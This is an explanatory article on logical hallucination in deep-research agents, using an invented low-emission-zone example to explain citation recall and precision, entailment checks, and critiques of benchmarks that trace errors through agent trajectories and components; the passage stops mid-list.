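# Logical hallucination in deep-research agents: causes, costs and grounding

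## How deep-research agents work and what a logical hallucination is

A deep-research agent is a language-model system that answers a question by repeatedly searching for, reading and summarising sources, then writing a report with citations. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training such agents, lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Kimi-Researcher and Gemini Deep Research among the prominent examples. In minutes, they finish work that would take a person days. Their reports are fluent and full of references, but the references often don't support the claims they are attached to. Sometimes the agent has made the claim up. In other cases, every fact in the passage is right but the conclusion does not follow from them. This error is sometimes called logical hallucination.

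Deep-research agents build on two earlier techniques. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in 2020, a model answers from documents fetched for the question. According to *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), early versions retrieved only once, from a predefined local collection, which works badly when the right second search depends on what the first one found. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, had models alternate reasoning steps with tool calls (requests to a search engine or another program). Deep-research agents repeat this alternation over many steps and then write a report. The first commercial products followed soon after. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) dates Google's Gemini Deep Research to 2024 and OpenAI's product to 2025.

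### The search loop

A user might ask a deep-research agent how the low-emission zone in Port Ellery, an invented city, has affected children's health. The zone charges old diesel vehicles to enter the centre.

The agent starts with a plan. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a scheme in which the model breaks the question into an ordered list of subgoals before it retrieves anything. For Port Ellery, these might be to find out when the zone opened, how traffic changed, and what happened to childhood asthma. The model then uses the plan and all the evidence so far to write search queries for each subgoal, so a date from one search can narrow the next.

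Searching and reading need very few tools. The formal description by Yu and colleagues has three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. At every step the agent picks an action on the basis of its history, meaning the question, everything it has observed and everything it has already done. On the Port Ellery question, a search brings up a report by the city's transport department and a fetch opens it. (An agent can also skip the fetch and work from the snippets, a shortcut that Yu and colleagues count as an error in its own right.)

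Many systems then compress what they read into notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long search soon fills that space with old pages. *WebResearcher* (2025) describes a thorough version in which the agent keeps a running report, merges each new finding into it, resolves conflicts with earlier findings, and carries the report forward in place of the raw pages. Compression is necessary, but it can easily remove a qualification, for example by shortening "Admissions fell here, as they did nationally" to "admissions fell".

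After each round, the agent either searches again or stops. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for an agent that checks claims. The agent goes back to planning queries only if it judges the evidence insufficient and has budget left. Each additional round uses tokens, money and time.

The last step is the report *r*, which Yu and colleagues write as a function of the question *q* and the pool of retrieved documents *D*: *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*). In practice, the report may not be written directly from those documents. In the open-source systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a searcher compresses pages, a researcher writes cited notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator, which directs the other components, assembles the final text. They compare this to a game of telephone. The component that writes the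 sentence about asthma may never have received the hospital's own page.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its plans, searches, retrieved texts and summaries for one question. An early mistake can affect every later step without being visible in the finished report. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) therefore labels every span of a trajectory with its stage, from planning and retrieval to the final answer. It also labels the spans without errors, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate for each stage. A stage may have many errors only because the agent spends most of its time there. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also measures hallucination along the whole trajectory.

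### Right facts, wrong conclusion

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), divides hallucinations into two types. Knowledge-based hallucinations come from missing or wrong information, and retrieval is the usual remedy. Logic-based hallucinations contain errors or inconsistencies in reasoning, and they are hard to spot because the content may be factually correct. The survey covers language models in general, including their arithmetic and code. For deep-research agents, a logical hallucination can be defined more narrowly as a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence the agent has, even if each fact in that evidence is correct.

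In the invented Port Ellery example, the agent has found two documents. The transport department's report records a 30 percent fall in diesel traffic in the two years after the zone opened in March 2021. A hospital bulletin records an 18 percent fall in children's asthma admissions over the same two years. Both figures are correct. The agent's finished report cites both documents for this sentence: "By cutting diesel traffic, the zone reduced child asthma admissions by 18 percent."

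Neither document deals with causes. Admissions might have fallen because of a new inhaler programme, or might have fallen just as fast in cities with no zone. The sentence is a logical hallucination because the evidence the agent had did not support its conclusion, even if that conclusion turns out to be true.

Someone who checks the two links will find that both work and that both sources are on topic, since one is about the zone and the other is about asthma in children. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why topic is a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. Retrieval systems commonly turn texts into lists of numbers and fetch the ones closest to the query. A claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y will bring up papers that mention X and Y, whether those papers demonstrate the effect, refute it or study something else, because the similarity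 score depends mostly on the shared names and hardly at all on the direction of the evidence.

An entailment check catches the error. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. To test the asthma sentence, we assume that everything in both documents is true and look for a situation in which the sentence is still false. The inhaler programme provides one, so the documents do not entail the sentence. They do entail the weaker claim that diesel traffic fell by 30 percent and child asthma admissions fell by 18 percent over the same period.

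This standard is demanding, because research consists largely of going beyond what the sources literally contain, but a good analyst shows the reasoning behind each step. *ReportLogic* (2026), which evaluates the logical quality of deep-research reports, treats missing reasoning as the fault. In one of its bad cases, a report lists plausible drivers and concludes that market demand will increase, but gives few of the intermediate links a reader would need to verify the causal claim. An entailment check flags both reckless inferences and reasonable ones whose author left out the argument. Flagging both is safer for a reader who has to decide whether to rely on the report, and a reasonable inference is easy to repair by writing the argument down.

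### Neighbouring errors and unsettled names

Three other errors look similar on the page:

- A fabrication is a claim that nothing the agent retrieved supports.
- A misattribution is a claim whose cited source does not support it, though another retrieved source does.
- A citation can also point to a source that does not exist.

Correcting the citation fixes a misattribution, and a dead link is easy to detect. But rearranging citations can't fix a logical hallucination, because the collected evidence as a whole doesn't support the claim.

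*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected reports from commercial agents in July 2025 and compared the cited statements with their sources. About 79 percent of the cited statements from OpenAI Deep Research matched, and about 73 percent of those from Gemini Deep Research. In one failure, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025) and others" with a method for training models to write database queries, in which the model earns a reward of 1 if its query returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. The link worked, and the cited paper described a reward scheme for that task, but Kulkarni was not among its authors. Kulkarni had published a different paper on the same subject, which the report did not cite. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's model had learned about it in training and merged the two papers.

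A link check and a topic check would both have passed that sentence. If the agent had retrieved Kulkarni's own paper and that paper supported the statement, the error is a misattribution. If the name came from the model's memory and no retrieved text backed it, the error is a fabrication. A reader can't tell which error it is from the finished report, but could from the agent's trajectory.

"Logical hallucination" is not a standard term. *HalluClear* (2026) uses it for breaks in the internal reasoning of agents that operate graphical interfaces, such as when an agent concludes that it must go back a page to find some meeting information. Rasheed and colleagues use "synthesis failures" for cases where the citations look valid but the sources do not support the claims, which also includes misattribution. Yu and colleagues use "synthesis hallucination" mostly for fabrication, in which an agent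 fills gaps in the evidence from the model's memory. The closest match is in *DeepFact*, where Huang and colleagues list "analysis-stage errors" that include reversing cause and effect and merging separate facts into a misleading claim. Others use "composition failures" for cases where a model has the right evidence but combines it wrongly. Error rates published under these names are therefore not directly comparable.

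### Scoring a report

To score a report, evaluators first split it into atomic claims, each small enough to check as a single fact. Here are five from the imaginary Port Ellery report, which also draws on a council notice about the zone's opening.

| Claim | Sources cited | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The zone opened in March 2021. | Transport report, council notice | Each source supports it |
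| 2. Diesel traffic fell by 30 percent in two years. | Transport report | The source supports it |
| 3. Child asthma admissions fell by 18 percent over the same period. | Transport report | No support there; the figure is in the hospital bulletin (misattribution) |
| 4. The zone caused the fall in admissions. | Transport report, hospital bulletin | No support, singly or together (logical hallucination) |
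| 5. Most parents in the city favour the zone. | None | No support in anything retrieved (fabrication) |

Citation recall is the share of the claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. All five claims in the passage need a citation, and the cited sources support two of them, so recall is 40 percent. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Three of the passage's six citations do, two on claim 1 and one on claim 2, so precision is 50 percent.

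Correcting the citation on claim 3 raises recall to 60 percent and precision to 67 percent. If both citations are then deleted from claim 4 but the sentence is kept, precision rises to 100 percent and recall stays at 60, yet the report is no more reliable than before. An agent can therefore raise its precision by leaving its worst claims uncited, which is one reason to look at recall first.

Recall also has a limitation, because it scores claims 4 and 5 both zero. The more detailed test by Hirsch and colleagues first extracts every passage in a component's input that might support a sentence. If those passages together do not fully support the sentence, the test labels it a hallucination, even if they support part of it. If they do fully support it, the test then checks the citations. It would label claim 3 a citation error and claims 4 and 5 both hallucinations. Distinguishing claims 4 and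 5 also requires checking whether the agent had true premises and inferred too much from them, or had no premises at all.

The way a report is split into claims also matters. Suppose a report says, "The zone opened in 2021, cutting asthma admissions by 18 percent." A careless split yields "the zone opened in 2021" and "asthma admissions fell by 18 percent". Both claims pass the check because the error was in the word "cutting", which the split removed. Any procedure for finding logical hallucinations has to either keep the causal link as a separate claim or check whole sentences. Huang and colleagues check whole sentences to avoid noise from imperfect splitting, and they label a sentence bad if any part of it is bad.

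Huang and colleagues point out that uncited claims are often the ones an agent has synthesised across documents, and a check that starts from citations skips them. *ReportBench* has two web-connected models check each uncited statement three times apiece, then takes the majority of the six verdicts. This measures whether a statement is likely to be true but not whether the agent had grounds for it, so a correct guess passes.

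People rarely do this checking by hand, since one report can contain hundreds of claims. They usually use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Hirsch and colleagues tested their judge, a version of GPT-5 mini, on 50 sentences that human annotators had also labelled, and it matched the final human verdict on 76 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the judge and the final human verdict and 0.71 between the human annotators. The judge is therefore somewhat worse than a second person, and a difference of a few points between two systems it scores deserves little weight.

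Human labels are less reliable than they look, though. Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level training check claims from reports in their own fields, and mixed in some claims whose correct labels were already known. Four fifths of these known claims contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8 percent of the known claims correctly. When they reviewed the evidence and arguments of successive checking agents, their accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9 percent.

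### Grounding

Grounding means tying each claim to identified evidence that supports it. A bibliography or a log of every page the agent opened is not enough, because neither records which passage supports which sentence. Huang and colleagues stress that a source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can be grounded in its source and still be wrong.

The hypothesis to test is that agents make fewer logical hallucinations, at lower cost, when they work from fixed and structured sources instead of the open web. It has three parts. The first is that structure leaves the agent less to infer. A knowledge graph is a database of entities joined by named relations, and a Port Ellery graph might link the zone to its opening date and the hospital to its admissions figures. If nobody has entered a "caused" relation between the zone and the admissions, a query for one returns nothing,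 which makes the gap easier to see than it would be in prose. The second part is that a bounded collection should need fewer searches, because the agent can search all of it. The third is that fixed sources make checking easier, because the person or model doing it sees the same text the agent saw, whereas a web page may have changed.

There are good reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Early RAG used fixed collections, and the field moved to the open web because many questions need material that no prepared collection contains. The hallucination survey by Li and colleagues recommends knowledge graphs mainly for domains where knowledge is stable and well bounded, such as medicine and law. It also warns that retrieving facts doesn't guarantee sound reasoning from them. This matters for the hypothesis because a logical hallucination is by definition an error that an agent can make even with correct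 facts. A program can detect from an empty query result that the graph has no causal link, but the language model that writes the next sentence can still use the word "caused".

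## DeepHalluBench: errors measured at each stage of the search

Most benchmarks for deep-research agents score only the final answer or report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues scored the whole trajectory in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, released in January 2026 and later revised. They ran six agents on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 hard questions, and measured errors in the agents' plans, notes and reports. They particularly blame uneven use of the evidence and early errors that later steps build on. Their measurements are useful, but they support the explanation about early errors less well than the paper's wording suggests.

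### Rebuilding the trajectories

Five of the agents are commercial products (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok), and the sixth is an open-source system from Salesforce. Commercial agents tend either to charge high prices for API access or to run only in a web page, without a structured log, so Zhan and colleagues worked from the web pages. They used parsers and language models to separate the displayed text into plans, links and findings, arranged these into rounds, and checked the result by hand against the page as a user would see it.

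This recovers only what the provider displays. If an agent reads a document that the interface doesn't list, the audit has no record of it.

A language model then splits the question into separate requirements, plans into single actions, and notes and reports into atomic claims with their citations attached. The 20 sampled trajectories averaged about 286 claims and 155 actions each.

Zhan and colleagues instruct the splitting model to drop speculative statements, such as those containing "may", "likely" or "seems". For the Port Ellery question, the audit would check "The zone reduced asthma admissions" but not "The zone likely reduced asthma admissions". A hedged conclusion can still be a bad inference, so the audit misses some logical hallucinations.

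### Four categories of error

The audit sorts errors into four categories. On the Port Ellery question they might look like this:

- Grounding: the agent makes a fabricated or misattributed claim, such as citing the transport report for the hospital's figure.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves asthma figures from similar cities without a zone and never uses them.
- Intent: the user asked about children, and the agent searches for admissions at all ages.
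- Propagation: the agent wrongly notes that the zone covers the whole city, then plans its next search on that basis.

DeepHalluBench has no separate category for logical hallucination. Its claim check will usually classify causal claims that go beyond the evidence as fabrications.

### The two-step claim check

The audit cuts each document into passages of 15 sentences and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small model trained to recognise entailment compares them with the claim, which passes if the model is more than 99 percent confident that a passage entails it. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the remaining cases. Claims in the final report must be supported by the documents they cite, while claims in the agent's notes can be supported by anything the agent has retrieved.

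A cited claim that fails is checked again against everything the agent retrieved. It counts as a misattribution if another document supports it and as a fabrication if none does. Claims from the agent's notes may be reflections on earlier findings, so the judge compares each one that fails with the ten most similar claims that have already passed, and can accept reasonable next-step inferences and common knowledge.

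The grounding score is:

(fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

An agent with 32 fabrications and 31 misattributions among 286 claims would score 63/286, or 22 percent.

Support has to come from a single document, which is a problem for research reports, whose purpose is to combine documents. Suppose the Port Ellery report claims that diesel traffic fell by a larger percentage than asthma admissions. This follows from the transport report's 30 percent and the hospital bulletin's 18 percent, but neither document supports it alone, so in a final report it would probably count as a fabrication. The claim that the zone caused the fall in admissions would probably count as one too. The total for fabrications can therefore include sound synthesis and logical hallucination as well as plain invention.

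In another respect, the check is lenient. Zhan and colleagues instruct the judge to accept conclusions that "naturally follow" from a passage unless the passage clearly contradicts them. The judge might therefore accept the causal claim on the basis of one article that mentioned both the zone and the falling admissions. Their instructions include an example in which the judge should refuse to infer a 15 percent rise in revenue from the announcement of a new product, but that passage lacks the figure as well as the causal link.

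On standard fact-checking datasets, the claim check was right 95.2 percent of the time for claims about facts in Wikipedia and 87.3 percent of the time for scientific claims. It may do worse on deep-research reports. Huang and colleagues note that existing fact-checkers usually target general-domain claims, and that no benchmark tested whether they transfer to such reports. Zhan and colleagues had two annotators label the 20 sample trajectories, about 8,800 units in all, and the annotators agreed well (kappa 0.83). But the team then used those labels to refine the checker over three rounds, so the labels aren't an independent test of it.

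Even a modest error rate in the checker can distort an agent's measured error rate. If the checker wrongly failed 10 percent of good claims and wrongly passed 10 percent of bad ones, an agent with a true error rate of 15 percent would have a measured rate of 22 percent.

### Scoring ignored evidence, plans and propagation

To measure ignored evidence, the audit groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question, with rank 1 the most relevant. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim. Each ignored cluster gets a penalty:

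penalty = size × inversion count / rank

Size is the number of passages in the cluster. The inversion count is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. The penalty is therefore largest when an agent skips a large, highly relevant cluster and uses less relevant ones instead.

Suppose the Port Ellery agent has retrieved four clusters:

| Rank | Subject of the cluster | Passages | Used? | Penalty |
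| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asthma admissions in similar cities without a zone | 2 | No | 2 × 3 / 1 = 6 |
| 2 | Diesel traffic in Port Ellery | 6 | Yes | – |
| 3 | Asthma admissions in Port Ellery | 3 | Yes | – |
| 4 | The council's vote on the zone | 4 | Yes | – |

The total penalty is 6. The final score is this total divided by the highest total possible with these clusters. The highest total comes from ignoring ranks 1 and 2 and using ranks 3 and 4, which gives (2 × 2 / 1) + (6 × 2 / 2) = 10, so the agent scores 0.6. If it had ignored only the council's vote, it would have scored 0, because no cluster ranks below that one.

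In this example, the agent ignored the evidence it needed to test whether the zone caused the fall in admissions. Of the four categories, this one comes closest to explaining how a logical hallucination arises. However, because the formula multiplies by size, it penalizes an agent half as much for ignoring a single passage that refutes its conclusion as for ignoring two passages that repeat each other. The audit also can't distinguish an agent that overlooked a passage from one that read it and had good reason to leave it out.

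The intent score adds two fractions:

(actions that depart from the question / all actions) + (neglected requirements / all requirements)

The denominators differ, so the sum is not a share of any single total, and reporting the two parts separately is clearer. The propagation score is the number of actions built on hallucinated claims divided by the total number of actions. For both kinds of faulty action, a model judge receives the user's question, the agent's earlier actions and the most relevant earlier findings.

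### Choosing questions that provoke errors

Zhan and colleagues started with 322 candidate questions from three existing benchmarks. Mind2Web 2 supplied search tasks, ReportEval supplied research questions that need synthesis, and BrowseComp supplied intricate puzzles with short answers. They ran two other open-source agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, on all the candidates. From each benchmark, they kept the 25 questions on which these agents had the highest average error scores.

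They then made 25 unanswerable questions by changing details in answerable ones. For example, one puzzle is set in a town where a stonemason carved the badge of a ship that sank on Easter Sunday. In the unanswerable version, the ship sank on Halloween. The team checked by hand that the evidence no longer yielded an answer. The final set has 50 open-ended questions, which call for a report, and 50 close-ended ones, which call for a short answer or a refusal.

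The 75 answerable questions are roughly the worst quarter of the candidates, so the error rates reflect performance under stress and don't estimate the share of bad claims in an everyday report. Using other agents to choose the questions avoids picking those on which a particular tested agent had already done badly, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that different agents might have selected a different set.

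### Results

The table gives ignored evidence as a score from 0 to 1 and everything else as a percentage. Lower is better throughout.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Both together | Ignored evidence | Actions off the question | Neglected requirements | Actions built on errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
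| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 22.8 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 27.7 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 32.0 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Between 22 and 32 percent of claims are fabricated or misattributed, depending on the agent. Four of the agents are within one percentage point of each other, too close to rank given the checker's own errors. In *ReportBench*, a similar 21 to 27 percent of statements were mismatched, but that benchmark covered only cited statements in finished reports, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

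The mix of errors varies more between agents than the total does. OpenAI's agent has one of the highest fabrication rates and the lowest misattribution rate, while Salesforce's agent misattributes twice as often as it fabricates. Some of this difference could arise because a commercial agent's interface may not list every document the agent found. If the support for a sound note or a misattributed claim in the report is in an unlisted document, it will look fabricated.

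Grok's results are consistent with this explanation. Its interface shows so little of the process that the audit couldn't score its plans, and Grok has the highest fabrication rate. Salesforce's agent is open source and has a low rate. But Perplexity's agent is closed and has the lowest rate, so hidden evidence can't fully explain the differences.

Salesforce's results are also relevant to the hypothesis that agents do better with a bounded set of sources. Its agent ignores far less of the relevant evidence than the others, and Zhan and colleagues suggest this is because it retrieves from a narrower range. But it also neglects the most requirements and has the most claims without proper support. Results from one agent that differs from the others in many ways can't confirm or refute the hypothesis, although retrieving from a narrower range evidently did not make this agent's citations accurate.

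Close-ended questions generally produced worse scores than open-ended ones. An agent writing a report can cover a gap in its research with broader material, but not when the answer must be a single name. Misattribution was the exception, because the long reports written for open-ended questions contain many more citations.

### Answering the unanswerable

The 50 close-ended questions divide evenly into answerable and unanswerable ones. Zhan and colleagues published each agent's accuracy on both halves and its overall refusal rate, from which the following counts can be worked out:

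| Agent | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused (correct) | Unanswerable: answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 3 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 14 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen | 0 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 7 |
| Grok | 6 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Gemini's agent refused none of the unanswerable questions, and Grok's refused only two. Qwen's and Salesforce's agents refused most of them but got no answerable questions right. An agent that refused every question would have got 25 of the 50 right, more than any of the six agents did.

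Refusals are only useful if they come more often on unanswerable questions. Salesforce's agent refused exactly 20 questions in each half, so its refusals didn't indicate which questions had answers. Gemini's refused seven questions, all of them answerable. Zhan and colleagues say that only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents can tell the two kinds apart. The counts partly support this for OpenAI's, which refused seven unanswerable questions and four answerable ones, but not for Perplexity's, which refused eight unanswerable questions and 13 answerable ones. Qwen's did better than either on this measure, although it never found a right answer. With only 25 questions in each half, small differences could easily be due to chance.

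### Whether early errors spread

Suppose the Port Ellery agent reads that the zone covers the city centre, but notes that it covers the whole city. The note is a fabrication. The agent then plans to compare Port Ellery with a neighbouring town instead of comparing districts inside and outside the zone. The plan would make sense if the note were right, so the audit counts it as propagation. Later the agent notes that the eastern suburbs lie inside the zone, which follows from the first error. Its final report claims that admissions fell by 18 percent "inside the zone", although the hospital's figure covers the whole city.

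The propagation score counts only one of these steps, the mistaken plan. The false claims about the suburbs and the admissions count toward the fabrication score, even though they come from the same mistake. Propagation can therefore make up under 2 percent of actions, at most about three in a trajectory of 155, even though Zhan and colleagues describe it as systemic.

Their case for the stronger description rests on a dependency graph in which each node is a hallucinated claim or action. An arrow runs from an earlier error to a later one if an entailment model is highly confident that the later error follows from the earlier one, or if the action check has found that a plan relies on a false claim. Following the arrows backwards leads to the error that started the chain. The team could build these graphs only for Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other agents don't expose enough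 of their notes and plans.

For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that start a chain fall in the first third of the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that early errors cascade through the later steps, but chance could produce nearly the same figure, because an error that starts a chain has to come before the errors that follow from it. If two errors are placed at random in a trajectory, the chance that both miss the first third is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the earlier one falls in the first third 5 times out of 9, or 56 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at every point, and chains of three or more errors would raise the chance figure further.

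Salesforce's agent makes fewer early errors that lead to others, and more than 40 percent of its errors occur in the last third. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to difficulty staying coherent over a long text.

An arrow also doesn't establish that one error caused another. Entailment between two false claims means that the agent could have derived one from the other, but it might not have. An arrow can appear when the agent repeats a false note in its final report, or when the underlying model twice produces a false claim it learned in training. A direct test would be to correct the early error, rerun the agent from that point, and see whether the later errors disappear. Without that test, it helps to record each component's inputs, as Hirsch and colleagues did when they traced errors through three open-source systems.

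Zhan and colleagues also used a language model to identify, in the annotated trajectories for the close-ended questions, the earliest error that made the final answer wrong. For most agents, the model most often selected a fabrication in the agent's notes. This is a plausible account of how wrong answers arise, but it relies on a guess about what would have happened without the error, and the model could choose only among errors that the audit had already flagged.

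Finding the decisive error is hard, and some benchmarks are devoted to it. *AgentHallu* collects 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks to test whether a model can find the step where an agent first went wrong and explain why. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, deep-research trajectories are especially messy because they mix harmful mistakes with failed searches, weak evidence and useful exploration. A language model suggested the paper's error labels, and experts then verified them.

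### The compounding-error model

A simpler reason to expect long searches to go wrong is that the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p* to the power *n*. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would therefore finish a 20-step task without error only about 36 percent of the time.

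The model gives absurd results when applied literally to DeepHalluBench. If 78 percent of claims are sound and a trajectory has 286 of them, the chance that all are sound is about 1 in 10^31. Yet OpenAI's agent, with about that rate of sound claims, got seven of the 25 answerable puzzles right. This is possible because many claims have no bearing on the final answer, an unsupported claim may be true, and an agent can recover from a false one.

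Errors are also not independent, because some questions are much harder than others and errors cluster in those runs. In the extreme case, 19 out of 20 runs are flawless and every step of the remaining run fails. Each step then succeeds 95 percent of the time on average, but the chance of a flawless run is 95 percent rather than the 36 percent expected if errors were independent.

Propagation makes errors cluster within a run. Suppose a step goes wrong 5 percent of the time after a sound step but 80 percent of the time after a bad one, because the agent corrects itself only 20 percent of the time. Over a long run, the share of bad steps settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 percent, which is four times the rate of new errors. After 20 steps, the chance that the agent has never gone wrong is 36 percent, but the chance that its latest step is sound is about 80 percent. The first figure matters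 to someone who relies on every sentence of a report, while the second matters more to someone who wants only a final answer.

If the agent in this example corrected itself half the time instead of one time in five, the share of bad steps would fall from 20 percent to 9. This is the best argument for the early error correction that Zhan and colleagues recommend. It holds even if most errors don't start early, but it assumes that errors cause later errors, which the graph doesn't establish.

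### Favouring early and repeated evidence

The other proposed cause is uneven use of evidence. Agents use far fewer passages from the later stages of a search than from the early ones, a pattern Zhan and colleagues call the anchor effect. Scores for ignored evidence also tend to rise in the later stages, even when the retrieved documents become more relevant. They suggest that an agent may stop attending to new and better information once its early findings have filled its context window.

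There is a more innocent explanation for part of this. The measure of relevance is how well the five best documents match the user's question, and a document can match it perfectly while repeating what the agent already knows. A careful human researcher would also take less from the tenth article on a subject than from the first. To separate the two explanations, one would need to measure how much of the late material was new. (Whether additional searching actually makes reports less accurate is a separate question, and answering it requires an experiment that varies the depth of the search.)

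Agents also seem to prefer repeated material. For every agent, the clusters of passages it used were larger on average than those it ignored. Gemini's agent used clusters averaging 4.0 passages and ignored clusters averaging 2.5. Zhan and colleagues call this homogeneity bias and conclude that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance.

But a cluster counts as used if any one of its passages supported a claim, so a large cluster has more chances to qualify. If an agent has no preference and uses each passage with a probability of 20 percent, a cluster of one passage counts as used 20 percent of the time and a cluster of four counts as used 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Some of the measured bias therefore comes from the definition. The results for Salesforce's and Grok's agents also show a correlation that is harder to dismiss. The more distinct clusters these agents retrieved,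 the more they neglected the relevant ones.

If the biases are real, they could easily lead to logical hallucination. Ten news articles might repeat that asthma fell after the Port Ellery zone opened, while one paper, found late in the search, reports the same fall in cities without a zone. An agent that favours early and repeated material would keep the articles and drop the paper. It would then conclude, without basis, that the zone caused the fall, even though all its facts were correct.

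### A stronger underlying model

Zhan and colleagues argue that these patterns come from the workflow and that a better language model won't remove them. They tested this on 20 of the questions by replacing the model inside Salesforce's agent and keeping the rest of the system the same.

| Measure | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall error score | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Late-stage propagation | 43.4% | 42.7% |
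| Early-stage use of evidence | 38.9% | 39.4% |
| Correlation between variety of evidence and neglect | 0.515 | 0.496 |

The overall error score fell by about 7 percent and the other figures hardly changed. This small improvement is hard to interpret because the score averages four category scores that Zhan and colleagues consider too different to add together when comparing agents. If the stages are thirds, as in their analysis of error chains, an even spread would put 33 percent of evidence use in the early stage. This agent's figure is 39 percent, so its bias toward early material is fairly mild.

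The test covers one agent, 20 questions and two models released in 2024 and 2025. It is reasonable evidence that upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did not fix this workflow. Showing that the workflow itself causes the errors would require keeping the model the same and changing the workflow, for instance by checking every note before the agent plans its next search.

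## Three open-source systems: which component introduced each error

The logs of an open-source system can show the exact text each component received and wrote. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to find which component introduced the unsupported sentences in finished reports. They tested Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. In all three, the orchestrator introduced most of the errors. Most of those errors were bad or missing citations in AI-Q and MS-Agent, which used stronger models, while most in TrajectoryKit were made-up claims.

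### Passing text between components

All three systems have the searcher, researcher and orchestrator described earlier, but connect them differently. A searcher passes on snippets (passages copied word for word), summaries or both.

In AI-Q, a commercial search service called Tavily acts as the searcher. For each query, it returns text from the top three results and a short written answer covering all three. The researcher reads both and writes a note with citations. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, part of the system's documentation, the orchestrator runs two rounds of research by default, updating its draft and looking for gaps after each. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report.

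MS-Agent has more layers than TrajectoryKit. Its searcher summarises each page separately, its researcher writes evidence notes with lists of sources, and a reporter drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it. TrajectoryKit's researchers search and read pages themselves and send their answers to the orchestrator, which can also request a digest of a single page. These answers have no numbered citation markers, so it can be hard to tell which page a sentence came from.

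Components pass on condensed text because long inputs also cause problems. According to NVIDIA's *How to Build Deep Agents for Enterprise Search*, AI-Q's researcher receives the planner's finished plan but not its reasoning, which saves tokens and makes the model less likely to overlook instructions in a long text.

However, each rewrite can drop a citation as well as a qualification, and an orchestrator that never sees the original page can't restore either.

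*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. It compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. The notes lost between 19 and 48 percent of what an agent gained from its history, depending on the model. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. In the games with the largest losses, writing each note from the full record instead of the previous note recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss under the same length limit. AI-Q and MS-Agent also write summaries of summaries, though writing a report is quite different from working out the rules of a game.

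Repeated editing can also damage text that an agent already has in full. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), three frontier models corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content over 20 interactions.

### Checking one component

Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence a component writes with the text that component received. They assume that the received text is correct, so an orchestrator that accurately repeats a researcher's false claim passes. A judge model discards sentences that don't need a citation and then checks the rest as follows:

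1. Copy out every passage in the component's input that supports the sentence, even partly.
2. Test whether these passages together entail the sentence. If they don't, the sentence is a hallucination.
3. Discard the passages that have no citation and test again. If the rest no longer entail the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. Find the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
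5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear among the sentence's own, and test once more. If these don't entail the sentence, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

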